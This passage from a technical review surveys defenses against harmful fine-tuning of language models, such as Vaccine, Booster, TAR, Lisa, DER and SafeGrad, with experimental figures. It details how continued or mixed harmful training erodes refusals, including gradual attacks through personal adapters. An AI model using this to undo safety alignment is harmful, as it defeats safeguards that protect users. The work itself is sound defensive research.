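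Booster worked much better than Vaccine when Huang and colleagues compared them. With film reviews and 10% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B had a harmful score of 33.7% after ordinary alignment, 28.3% with Vaccine and 8.3% with Booster. At 20% harmful examples, the scores were 61.7%, 55.2% and 25.5%. (In the original Vaccine experiments, which used different alignment data and training settings, the same model scored 48.2% with Vaccine at 10%.)

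Like Antibody, Booster did much worse on the general instructions of AlpacaEval. With 10% harmful examples, Booster lowered the harmful score only from 40.7% to 36.7%, and Vaccine raised it to 43.4%. This may again be partly because training was longer, at about 7,000 steps compared with 2,000 for the film reviews.

### How far the protection reaches

During alignment, Vaccine simulates shifts of length $\rho$, and Booster simulates one step of length $\alpha$. Both methods rely on later training staying close enough to these simulated changes for the protection to hold.

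Suppose, for example, that a model has a single weight and that hardening has made the harmful loss almost flat near the weight's released value. The slope is 0.02 over a distance of 0.5, and 3 beyond that. At a learning rate of 0.1, each harmful gradient step on the flat part moves the weight by $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$, so crossing it takes 250 steps. If the slope were 3 throughout, each step would move the weight by 0.3, and crossing the same distance would take two steps.

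A per-request update of five steps moves this weight by 0.01, a fiftieth of the way across the flat part, and the system then discards the change. A personal adapter that takes five harmful steps every night crosses the flat part in 50 nights. The harmful loss falls by only 0.01 over those nights, so a nightly test would show almost nothing before the next step lowers the loss by 0.9.

Ordinary training data can also move the weight out of the flat part sooner. If harmless examples push the weight in the same direction with a slope of 1, each step moves it by 0.1, and it leaves the flat part after five steps. Hardening the model against harmful gradients does not shrink the gradients from harmless data. In a real model, most harmless data will push in other directions, but the drift that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured during training on Dolly shows that some of the movement can be in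 the harmful direction.

Such a plateau in the harmful loss is only one way these defenses might work. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), who reviewed fifteen of them, also use this explanation in *A Few Steps Further*, but note that no one has shown it holds for every method. Booster's penalty is designed to flatten the harmful loss directly. Vaccine doesn't use harmful answers during training, so it may protect refusals without flattening that loss.

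The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects how much a plateau helps. The example used plain gradient descent, in which a small gradient means a small step. The tests of Vaccine and Booster used AdamW, which divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. If the gradient is steady, AdamW moves the weight by about the learning rate at every step, whether the slope is 0.02 or 3. Training on purely harmful data could then cross the plateau about as fast as steep ground. In mixed data, the harmless examples would mostly set the typical size, so the small harmful gradients would still have little influence. This is conjecture, but if it is right, hardening should work better for a mixed stream than for a wholly harmful input. A service that makes per-request updates might also get more protection from plain gradient steps than from AdamW.

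The protection does wear off in measurements on real models. Huang and colleagues kept the share of harmful examples at 10% and increased the total number of examples. This also increased the number of training steps, because the model always made 20 passes through the data.

| Examples | Gradient steps | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 4.5% | 3.8% |
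| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 53.6% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 66.7% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |

By 5,000 steps, Vaccine made almost no difference to the harmful score, and Booster had lost much of its advantage. The number of harmful examples also rose from 50 to 250, so the table doesn't show how much of this loss came from longer training and how much from more harmful data. In a live stream of user inputs, both would increase together anyway.

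The table also shows that simulating a single step with Booster still gave useful protection after 2,000 real ones. But a provider can't extend the protection just by simulating a larger step. With $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of 0.1, the harmful score rose to 72.4%, far worse than with no simulation. Huang and colleagues suggest that such a large step no longer resembles real training and may also make the alignment stage unstable.

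### Longer rehearsals and deliberate collapse

A provider can instead simulate many small steps. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) does this with TAR, a method designed for models whose weights anyone can download. During hardening, TAR simulates attacks of 64 fine-tuning steps, measures how safe the attacked model is, and adjusts the original weights so that the model is safer after such an attack.

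Such protection can be narrow. When an early version of the hardening aimed to maximize the attacker's loss, the model's loss was very high for the first few steps of the attack but low afterwards, which satisfied the objective without stopping the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had more success training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, which kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

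They then tested Llama-3-8B against up to 26 attacks, which by default lasted 500 steps, about eight times the rehearsed length. On multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, the undefended model answered 70.5% correctly. After the attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So protection can extend well beyond the rehearsed length. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 67.3% to 54.7%, a large loss for users who never attack the model.

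TAR was less effective at preserving refusals, which matter more for a chatbot. After five kinds of attack, jailbreaks succeeded on average 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10 before any attack.

Another group of methods lets the attacker make progress but tries to ruin the model in the process. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, call theirs SEAM. It computes the gradient $g_a$ on harmful examples and the gradient $g_b$ on ordinary ones, and adds their cosine similarity to the training loss:

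$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta) = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

The similarity is −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions. In that case, a training step that makes harmful answers more likely also makes ordinary answers less likely, so the attacker ends up with a useless model. SEAM also trains the model to refuse and raises its loss on harmful answers, so the attacker has to take more steps, which damage the model further.

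Wang and colleagues attacked a SEAM version of Llama-2-7B for 250 steps with 1,000 harmful examples. At the highest learning rate, its average score on general tests fell from 50.9% to below 30%, and on some tests it did little better than guessing. *CTRAP* (2025) describes a related method that simulates one harmful update and trains the model to break down after such an update. Harmless training does not trigger the breakdown, and mixed data triggers it more gradually.

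Designing a model to collapse under harmful fine-tuning makes sense when someone has stolen the weights. In a live service, the value of this defense depends on who else uses the weights. If an update made for a single request collapses, the attacker gets gibberish and the system deletes the update. If a personal adapter collapses, a hostile user has ruined only their own assistant, but someone who pasted in harmful text by accident would lose theirs too. If everyone shares one model, this defense might let a hostile group break the service for all users.

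Some evidence suggests that this sabotage would be difficult. When Wang and colleagues trained on a mixture with 20% harmful examples, the SEAM model kept an average score of 50.8% on the general tests, and its harmfulness score was 9.5%, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. They describe this experiment as a gradual loss of usefulness, but the published scores hardly change. The result is encouraging for a service with mixed data, though a shared model could receive harmful examples for much longer than this short attack lasted.

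### Training beyond the rehearsal

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They first grouped fifteen defenses into four loss templates, according to how each defense represents the future attacker. Besides the methods above, the fifteen include RepNoise, which pushes activations on harmful text toward random noise, and SDD, which teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. They also include VAA, which trains under small weight changes and gives more influence to the safety examples on which the model does worst.

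| Template | What the training protects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Robust alignment | Refusals within a limited shift of activations or weights | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA |
| Information removal | Activations on harmful text as they are during hardening | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | The model's state after a simulated attack | Booster, Antibody, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | A link between harmful learning and loss of ability | SEAM, SDD |

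With both Vaccine and Booster, the provider trains the model against a limited version of the attacker, and nothing maintains the protection once fine-tuning starts to change the weights. Zloczower and colleagues argue that enough further training should therefore change the model more than the defense was trained to withstand.

Six defenses were applied to four open chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The defenses were Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and a method that trains the model to unlearn harmful answers. Every model was then fine-tuned on 9,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. A judge model rated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how useful the models' answers to 1,000 other harmful requests were for the harmful purpose.

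Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs with a defended model, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, at most 0.013 below the undefended model's 0.528.

The count of 72 out of 72 includes increases as small as 0.022, so the comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. In most runs, harmfulness also began to rise during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model. If the defenses simply created a plateau, they would be expected to delay this rise for a long time, but often they did not. This would fit the suggestion about AdamW, since Zloczower and colleagues used it on purely harmful data.

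The exception was VAA on Zephyr, whose harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every learning rate. But the hardening had already reduced the model's score on general questions from the original Zephyr's 0.664 to 0.425, and at the highest learning rate it ended at 0.378. A provider is unlikely to want to release such a model as a general assistant. On Qwen3, VAA's harmfulness reached 0.363 at the highest learning rate before falling to 0.241, while general ability dropped from 0.455 to 0.255.

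The collapse trap didn't reliably stop the attack either. On Zephyr at the highest learning rate, CTRAP's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its score on general questions fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker still had a fairly capable model.

This test is much harsher than a normal stream of user inputs, because every example was harmful and contained a harmful answer. The invented chatbot, which receives 1,000 harmful inputs a day, would take nine days to collect 9,000 without its filter and 900 days with it. Many of those inputs would be questions without answers, and they would be mixed with millions of ordinary messages. The Booster experiments in the table used 10% harmful data, which is probably closer to a shared update, although even that share is high.

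The test is more realistic for a personal adapter. A user who types 50 questions with answers every day supplies 9,000 in 180 days, and all of them can be harmful. Hardening is unlikely to stop this user unless the provider also screens or limits what the adapter learns.

The same experiments are weak evidence about very short updates, because the learning rate rose gradually from zero over the first 337 steps and was only about 1% of its maximum by the fifth. A small change in harmfulness at that point wouldn't show that a hardened model is safe after a five-step per-request update at the full learning rate. Zloczower and colleagues also ran each setting only once and tested no defense based on information removal.

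### Repeating the hardening during deployment

If protection wears off as the weights move, the provider could renew it at intervals. In the one-weight example, 50 harmful steps move the weight across a fifth of the flat part of the loss curve. Another round of hardening then might push the weight back or flatten the loss around its new position. The provider would again be doing safety work during deployment, and part of the method's appeal was avoiding this. But it still wouldn't need to read users' messages, because the hardening uses the provider's own data.

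Work on continual learning gives some reason to think this could help. In *Perturbing to Preserve*, Zhou, Gao and Xu (2026) found that models learning from a changing stream of data could quickly forget examples they had learned correctly, after only minor changes to their weights. They attribute this partly to oscillating weights and partly to examples in sharp regions of the loss, where a small change in the weights greatly increases the loss. Their method keeps a running average of the weights and applies small perturbations during training to flatten the sharp regions. It doesn't need to know where one task ends and the next begins, which suits a stream of user inputs.

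Zhou and colleagues report that models retained considerably more knowledge with this method, but retaining knowledge is easier than continuing to refuse under attack. New data about one subject usually disturbs older knowledge by accident, whereas a harmful request paired with a compliant answer directly trains the model not to refuse, and a hostile user can keep supplying such examples. The result supports regular perturbation as a way to reduce accidental forgetting, but it is much weaker evidence that repeated Vaccine or Booster training would stop an attack.

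The computing time for refreshes would depend on the kind of update. Booster's alignment stage took 1.86 hours for about 10,000 steps, or 0.67 seconds per step, so a 100-step refresh would take just over a minute on similar hardware. That is a small addition for a shared model that trains every hour, although a larger model would need more time. Refreshing a million personal adapters would take about 18,600 hours of computing time every night. The provider could instead refresh only adapters that had moved a certain distance from the original model. Per-request updates don't need a refresh because each one starts again from the hardened weights.

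Repeated hardening could also repeat its side effects. TAR reduced general ability considerably in a single round, and Vaccine became less accurate as its perturbations grew. Booster usually matched or exceeded ordinary alignment in accuracy on the customer's task. But those tests applied Booster only once, so a provider would need to measure usefulness and over-refusal after every refresh.

Per-request updates fit the premise of these defenses best, since they are short and are discarded after each request. However, the experiments in this section used ordinary fine-tuning, not test-time training. The rehearsals also paired harmful questions with harmful answers, whereas a per-request update may train on the question alone. A flat loss for harmful answers doesn't guarantee a flat loss for the questions. A provider could test whether the defenses still work in this setting by hardening one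 of the models that Antonelli and colleagues tested, such as Qwen3 8B, and repeating their one-step and five-step attacks with the plain request, with user-supplied examples and with a target answer. The comparison should include both plain gradient steps and AdamW.

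## Mixing safety examples into every round of training

Vaccine and Booster harden a model once, before release, and their protection fades as later training moves the weights. With replay, the provider mixes stored safety examples into each round of training, so the model keeps practicing refusals while it learns from users. Because the provider chooses these examples, replay can counteract harmful inputs that no filter recognized. But replay takes computing time during deployment, and too many refusals can teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

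### Plain mixing

The simplest version adds safety examples to the users' data and trains on everything together. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tested this method, which later papers call SafeInstr, in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe answers, mostly refusals, to 2,000 harmful questions, and added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Adding a few hundred, about 3% of the data, made LLaMA 7B much safer without significantly reducing its general ability. When they added too many, the models began to refuse harmless questions such as how to kill weeds.

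These models started without safety alignment, and the Alpaca data contained no deliberate attack. The experiment therefore shows how few examples it takes to teach refusals. Preserving refusals may be harder when other examples in the same batch teach the model to comply.

With safety examples $(x_s, y_s)$ and user examples $(x_u, y_u)$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_s \mid x_s)\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)\big]$$

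In plain mixing, $\alpha$ is the share of safety examples, so 600 of them among 20,000 others give about 0.03. Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because the best value depends on the task. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found that a fairly wide range of values worked when training on code, but only a narrow range worked for mathematics. A fine-tuning service could choose a value for each customer, but a chatbot's mix of tasks changes constantly.

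### Lisa and its moving anchor

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between the two kinds of data. The system trains for $K_1$ steps on safety examples, then for $K_2$ steps on user data, and repeats the cycle. Equal phases of 500 steps lowered the harmful score of Llama-2-7B from 51.6% to 46.0%, but with a cheaper split of 100 safety steps and 900 user steps it was 48.4%. The weights also moved further within each phase when the safety phase was short. Lisa therefore adds a penalty on the distance from the weights at the last switch:

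$$\tilde w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; f(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - w_t\rVert^2$$

$$w_{t+1} = \arg\min_w\; h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert w - \tilde w_{t+1}\rVert^2$$

Here $f$ is the loss on safety examples, $h$ is the loss on user data, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. The first line is the safety phase and the second is the user phase.

Suppose a model has a single weight and the user data pull it upward with a constant force of 0.5, so $h(w) = -0.5w$. With $\rho = 1$ and an anchor at $a$, the user phase minimizes $-0.5w + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2$, which is lowest at $w = a + 0.5$. Each user phase therefore ends 0.5 from its anchor. If that endpoint becomes the next anchor, ten rounds can move the weight by 5, even though no round moves it by more than 0.5. If the anchor stays fixed at the released weight, the distance from the released weight is still 0.5 after any number of rounds.

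Lisa's anchor moves, so the penalty alone doesn't limit drift in the long run. The safety steps have to pull the weight back, but the penalty also limits how far they can move it from the latest user checkpoint. If the safety loss is $f(w) = \tfrac{c}{2}w^2$, lowest at the released weight of 0, a safety phase that starts at $w_t$ ends at $w_t/(1+c)$. With $c = 1$, it halves the distance to 0, and the weight eventually alternates between 0.5 and 1. With $c = 0.1$, it removes only an eleventh of the distance, and the weight eventually alternates between 5 and 5.5.

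When $c = 0$, the safety steps don't undo any of the damage. This happens when a change in the weights weakens refusals on subjects that the stored examples don't cover. The narrow damage that Feng and colleagues found, which barely affected requests from other sessions, could be of this kind.

Huang and colleagues also ran Lisa without any safety steps, which in effect fixed the anchor at the initial weights. When 10% of the examples were harmful and the rest were film reviews, the harmful score was 32.3%, compared with 40.2% for full Lisa, but accuracy on the reviews fell from 94.8% to 87.3%. In a similar run on mathematics, accuracy was 4.2%, about the same as for a model trained only on safety data. A fixed anchor with a strong penalty can preserve refusals by preventing the model from learning much.

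The model had a harmful score of about 34% even when it trained only on safety examples, so Lisa's 40.2% was an increase of about 6 percentage points, compared with nearly 18 for ordinary training. Lisa also worked well with other defenses. Averaged over several harmful ratios, the harmful score was 39.6% with Lisa alone and 32.9% with Lisa on a model hardened by Vaccine. In a separate test, the score was 39.1% with a content filter alone, 39.9% with Lisa alone, and 34.2% with both, which was close to the starting level.

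### Replaying the original model's outputs

Dark experience replay (DER) stores more than a prompt and a refusal. It also keeps the original model's logits, the raw scores for every possible next token before the model converts them to probabilities. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, adapted DER from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The loss is

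$$L_{\text{DER}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored}}\big[\lVert f_\theta(x) - z\rVert^2\big]$$

where CE is the usual loss on the users' answers, $f_\theta(x)$ are the current logits and $z$ are the stored ones. If the original model gave the first word of a refusal a logit of 8 and the first word of a compliant answer a logit of 3, and training has changed these to 6 and 5, the two words together contribute $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ to the penalty.

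DER's stored logits never change, so they act as a fixed anchor for the model's outputs on the stored prompts. The weights can still move a long way if those outputs stay the same. This should leave more room for learning than a fixed anchor on the weights, but it gives no direct protection on prompts unlike the stored ones.

Learning without forgetting (LwF) needs no stored safety examples. It compares the current model's last internal state, $h_\theta(x)$, with that of the safety-aligned model on the users' own data:

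$$L_{\text{LwF}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{\text{safe}}}(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

The protection therefore depends on what users type, which makes LwF easy to run on live data but also gives hostile users more influence over it.

### Removing the part of a gradient that conflicts with safety

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) uses stored examples to correct the users' gradient. At each step, the system computes a gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ on user data and a gradient $g_{\text{safe}}$ on stored safety examples. A negative product $g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$ means that a small step that helps with the user data would make refusals less likely. In that case, the system removes the conflicting part:

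$$g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} - \frac{g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

For example, if $g_{\text{user}} = (1, -2)$ and $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 1)$, their dot product is −2 and the corrected gradient is $(1, 0)$. The model still learns from the first component, and the safety loss stays about the same.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, use the same correction but then add the safety gradient:

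$$g_{\text{final}} = g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{safe}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the weight on safety. With $\rho = 1$, the example gives $(1, 1)$, so the step also repairs some of the earlier damage. Their safety loss measures how far the model's probabilities on stored prompts have moved from the original model's. For a harmful prompt $x$, it is

$$L_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, P_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

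Like DER, it preserves the original model's full range of likely answers instead of teaching one refusal.

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B on film reviews and raised the share of harmful examples from 5% to 25%. The harmful score rose from 3.1% to 37.5% with SafeInstr and from 13.1% to 44.5% with Lisa, but only from 3.3% to 4.2% with SafeGrad. The average cosine similarity between the two gradients was −0.16 on wholly harmful data and 0.02 on harmless data, so harmless data seemed to cause no conflict on average. However, Zhang and colleagues found mostly negative similarities even for harmless mathematics and code, so the correction may affect ordinary learning more often than this average suggests.

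AdamW, which both teams used, could weaken this protection because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent typical size. Suppose the safety gradient is $(1, 1)$ and the corrected user gradient is $(1, -1)$, so they are at right angles. If those sizes are 2 and 1, AdamW turns the user gradient into $(0.5, -1)$, which conflicts with the safety gradient again. Neither team reports testing for this effect. A provider could apply the correction after AdamW's rescaling instead.

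Zhang and colleagues' own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), needs only one stored refusal. When the user gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, SPF removes the safety gradient's ten or so strongest directions from the user gradient in each block of weights. After five passes through 100 harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B had an ASR of 1.9% with SPF and 95.5% without a defense. Accuracy on mathematics and code hardly changed when they trained on those tasks. But they measured usefulness by task accuracy and general knowledge, not by over-refusal.

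They also prove a limit on how much the safety loss $\mathcal{L}_s$ can rise over $T$ steps while the model lowers the user loss $\mathcal{L}_u$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_s(\theta_T) - \mathcal{L}_s(\theta_0)\big] \le \kappa_s\eta\,\big(\mathcal{L}_u(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}_u(\theta_T)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa_s\kappa_u\,\eta^3\sigma^2\,T$$

Here $\kappa_s$ and $\kappa_u$ limit how sharply the two losses curve, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the user gradients. The last term grows in proportion to the number of steps. A provider can keep it small by lowering the learning rate if the fine-tuning job has a known length, but if updates continue indefinitely, the bound eventually becomes too loose to guarantee anything.

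### Results on poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues compared most of these methods under the same conditions. They first trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it for three passes on 5,000 examples, most of them mathematics problems. The methods that use stored examples had 250 of them. The table gives ASR on harmful requests at several harmful ratios, and over-refusal at $p = 0.1$.

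| Method | ASR, $p = 0$ | ASR, $p = 0.1$ | ASR, $p = 0.2$ | ASR, $p = 0.3$ | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% | 1.3% |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8% | – | – | – |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 3.9% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | – | – | – |
| LwF | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% | 3.0% |

Lisa and DER both worked well, and DER held up slightly better as the harmful share grew. Math accuracy at $p = 0.1$ fell from 22.4% without a defense to 20.0% with Lisa and 20.8% with DER. Storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised ASR only to 3.1% with Lisa and 3.5% with DER. The methods differed more on Mistral-7B, where ASR was 19.5% with Lisa and 7.1% with DER.

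A-GEM preserved refusals when models were fine-tuned on harmless data, but not when the data was poisoned. Alssum and colleagues attribute the failure to the direct conflict between harmful answers and refusals. SafeGrad faces the same conflict but did much better in Yi and colleagues' experiments, probably because it also trains on safety at every step. Small errors can add up if a method only tries to prevent damage and never repairs it.

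LwF's result at $p = 0.1$ is doubtful because Alssum and colleagues' main comparisons report exactly the same ASR with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which would be a remarkable coincidence. LwF's collapse at $p = 0.2$ is a better guide to how it behaves under attack.

Lisa's results also vary a great deal between papers. With film reviews and $p = 0.1$, the share of harmful answers was 40.2% in the original experiments, 26.8% in Yi and colleagues' and 6.6% in Alssum and colleagues'. The papers used different safety judges, different starting models and different numbers of training passes (20, 10 and 3, respectively). Huang and colleagues' model gave harmful answers to about a third of the test prompts before it saw any harmful user data, so Lisa could hardly have brought it down to 6.6%. A provider should therefore not expect 1.8% from its own model without testing it.

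### Erosion over successive tasks

Models that train on user inputs go through many rounds of training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) tested three rounds in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B chat models on code, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders, with 5,000 harmless examples per task. They merged each LoRA adapter into the weights before starting the next task.

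Without replay, ASR rose on average from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral. ASR ended above its starting level in every order, but the order mattered a lot. For Llama, the final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Training on science questions first raised ASR only to 10.4%, whereas the orders that ended with science questions had an average final ASR of 47.7%. This fits the finding of Wang, Zhang and colleagues that the same amount of drift does more damage late in training.

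The models also became less safe when the task stayed the same. Training on three successive batches of code, with a third as much data in total, raised the attack success rate by 17.5 percentage points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama. A personal coding assistant could therefore become less safe even if its user never changed subject.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then mixed 500 stored examples into each task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They compared training on the stored answers, matching the original model's logits, and doing both. The table gives averages over three of the six orders. "Hard" over-refusal is measured on harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, and "standard" over-refusal is measured on XSTest, a more common test set.

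| Model | Training | ASR | Hard over-refusal | Standard over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Before the tasks | 52.1% | 13.0% | 4.8% |
| Mistral | No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Mistral | Stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 28.0% |
| Mistral | Original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 7.9% |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 17.3% |
| Llama | Before the tasks | 5.8% | 72.4% | 4.8% |
| Llama | No replay | 38.3% | 11.1% | 3.5% |
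| Llama | Stored answers | 1.2% | 77.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama | Original logits | 4.9% | 74.9% | 4.5% |
| Llama | Both | 1.4% | 72.3% | 10.5% |

Training on stored refusals made both models very safe, but it also made them refuse far more harmless requests. Matching the original logits kept both safety and refusals of harmless requests near their starting levels. This is useful if the original model is well aligned, but Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests, as it had at the start. A provider with a model like Mistral would do better to improve the model's safety before release and then match its outputs than to correct it through replay.

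The mix of stored examples also affects over-refusal and ASR. In two of the Mistral orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado stored equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests and trained on both signals. Hard over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 percentage points, and ASR rose by 1 to 6 points.

Training without replay lowered Llama's hard over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%, because the model had become more willing to comply with everything. An undefended model is therefore a misleading baseline for over-refusal. In the experiment by Alssum and colleagues, DER's rate of 14.4%, compared with 1.3%, may simply reflect some over-refusal preserved from the original safety training.

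Scores on the three tasks were similar with and without replay, so a provider that tracked only those scores would have missed the change in over-refusal. Tracking the model's internals could also mislead. Earlier research found a "refusal direction" in the model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless prompts. On Mistral, matching the logits kept this direction almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, while training on stored answers rotated it to 0.718. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the refusal direction moved would have flagged the model trained on stored answers, which was the safer of the two, with an ASR of 1.0%.

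### Longer training

Replay slows the loss of refusals but often doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, which started with an attack success rate of 1.5%, for different numbers of passes through the same data.

| Data | Passes | No defense | SafeInstr | Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 5 | 95.5% | 25.4% | 12.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 20 | 100% | 64.7% | 55.8% |
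| Mathematics | 5 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Mathematics | 20 | 14.5% | 13.5% | 11.9% |
| Code | 5 | 28.5% | 20.0% | 14.8% |
| Code | 20 | 45.0% | 38.5% | 32.4% |

ASR kept rising with both methods, even on harmless data. After 20 passes through the math problems, Lisa lowered it by less than 3 percentage points. DeepAlign, the best of the four existing defenses they tested, trains the model to return to a refusal after the first few words of a harmful answer. Its ASR on the harmful examples still rose from 4.6% after five passes to 26.4% after 20. They report that ASR stayed close to zero throughout with SPF, but other researchers would need to confirm this.

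Extra passes over the same data aren't quite equivalent to more user data, because the model may memorize repeated examples. A live system might train on each message only once, so the three-task experiment is more relevant in that respect. Its result for replay is also more hopeful, but three rounds are very few compared with a year of nightly updates.

### The mixing ratio when traffic changes

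All these experiments used finished datasets, so the provider knew the amount of user data in advance and could choose the number of safety examples to match. In a live system, users determine the amount of data. Suppose a provider adds 500 safety examples to each hourly shared update, which normally contains 5,000 user messages. Safety examples then make up 9% of the data. If traffic rises to 50,000 messages, their share falls to 1%, and the model may refuse fewer harmful requests. If traffic falls to 500 messages at night, their share rises to 50%, and the model may learn to refuse too much.

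The provider should therefore fix the share of safety examples instead of their number, or limit how many messages it trains on per update. A fixed share stops users from diluting the safety examples, but it doesn't stop a hostile group from raising the harmful ratio. Yi and colleagues always used 100 safety examples for 1,000 user examples, and SafeInstr still failed at high harmful ratios. The provider would still need the limits on each account's contribution.

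A personal adapter has the opposite problem: there is too little user data. If a user types 50 messages a day, replaying all 500 safety examples every night would outnumber the user's messages ten to one. Replaying five a night would keep safety examples at 9% of the training data, and the system could get through all 500 in 100 nights. This would add only about 10% to the number of training examples, which is practical even for a million adapters.

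A shared model that replayed the same 500 examples every hour would train on each one 8,760 times a year. Once it had memorized the refusals, their loss would be close to zero, so replaying them would no longer correct the weights when refusals weakened on other prompts. Alssum and colleagues tested Refresh Learning, a method designed to prevent such memorization, on harmless data. It kept the attack success rate at or below 0.2%, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 95.4% to 87.3%. Regularly replacing some of the stored examples would probably be simpler.

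### Delay for a waiting user

Lisa added about 8% to the time per training step, and Huang and colleagues list the extra computation for every fine-tuning request as their main concern. This hardly matters for nightly or hourly training, but it matters more for per-request updates because the user is waiting. Lisa's usual schedule also doesn't fit per-request updates. It runs 100 safety steps for every 900 user steps, so an update of five steps would include only about half a safety step.

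The system could instead include a safety example in every step. If the stored prompt and refusal total 50 tokens, they add almost nothing to the work of training on a 300-page lease, but they more than triple it for a 20-token question. With gradient correction, the provider may be able to avoid most of this work. Every request starts from the same weights $\theta_0$, so the provider can compute the safety gradient at those weights once and store it. For an adapter with 20 million weights, this takes about 40 megabytes. The stored gradient would be exact for the first step and gradually less accurate after that.

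Discarding the update after each request also solves the problem of the moving anchor, because the penalty is always on distance from $\theta_0$ and drift can't build up from one user to the next. The provider could use a fairly strong penalty, since the model doesn't need to learn a whole new task from one input. Too strong a penalty, however, would make the update pointless.

Zhang and colleagues' test with 100 harmful examples is probably the closest to a short, wholly harmful update. At the batch size of 64 from their main experiments, five passes would take only about 10 steps on user data. Lisa's 12.0% and SPF's 1.9% are therefore encouraging, but each step averaged over many different requests, and all the examples contained answers.

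### Safety examples and the training loss

Stored refusals are easiest to mix in when the model learns by imitating answers, because the same loss then applies to both kinds of data. If the model trains only on the text of users' messages, the provider can still add a separate loss for the stored refusals, as DER and SafeGrad do when they combine two different losses. However, a harmful question without an answer may not produce a gradient that detectably conflicts with refusal. In that case, A-GEM would leave the gradient unchanged, while SafeGrad would still add its usual safety step. Repeating the plain-request attack of Antonelli and colleagues with one stored refusal in each step would be a simple way to test this.

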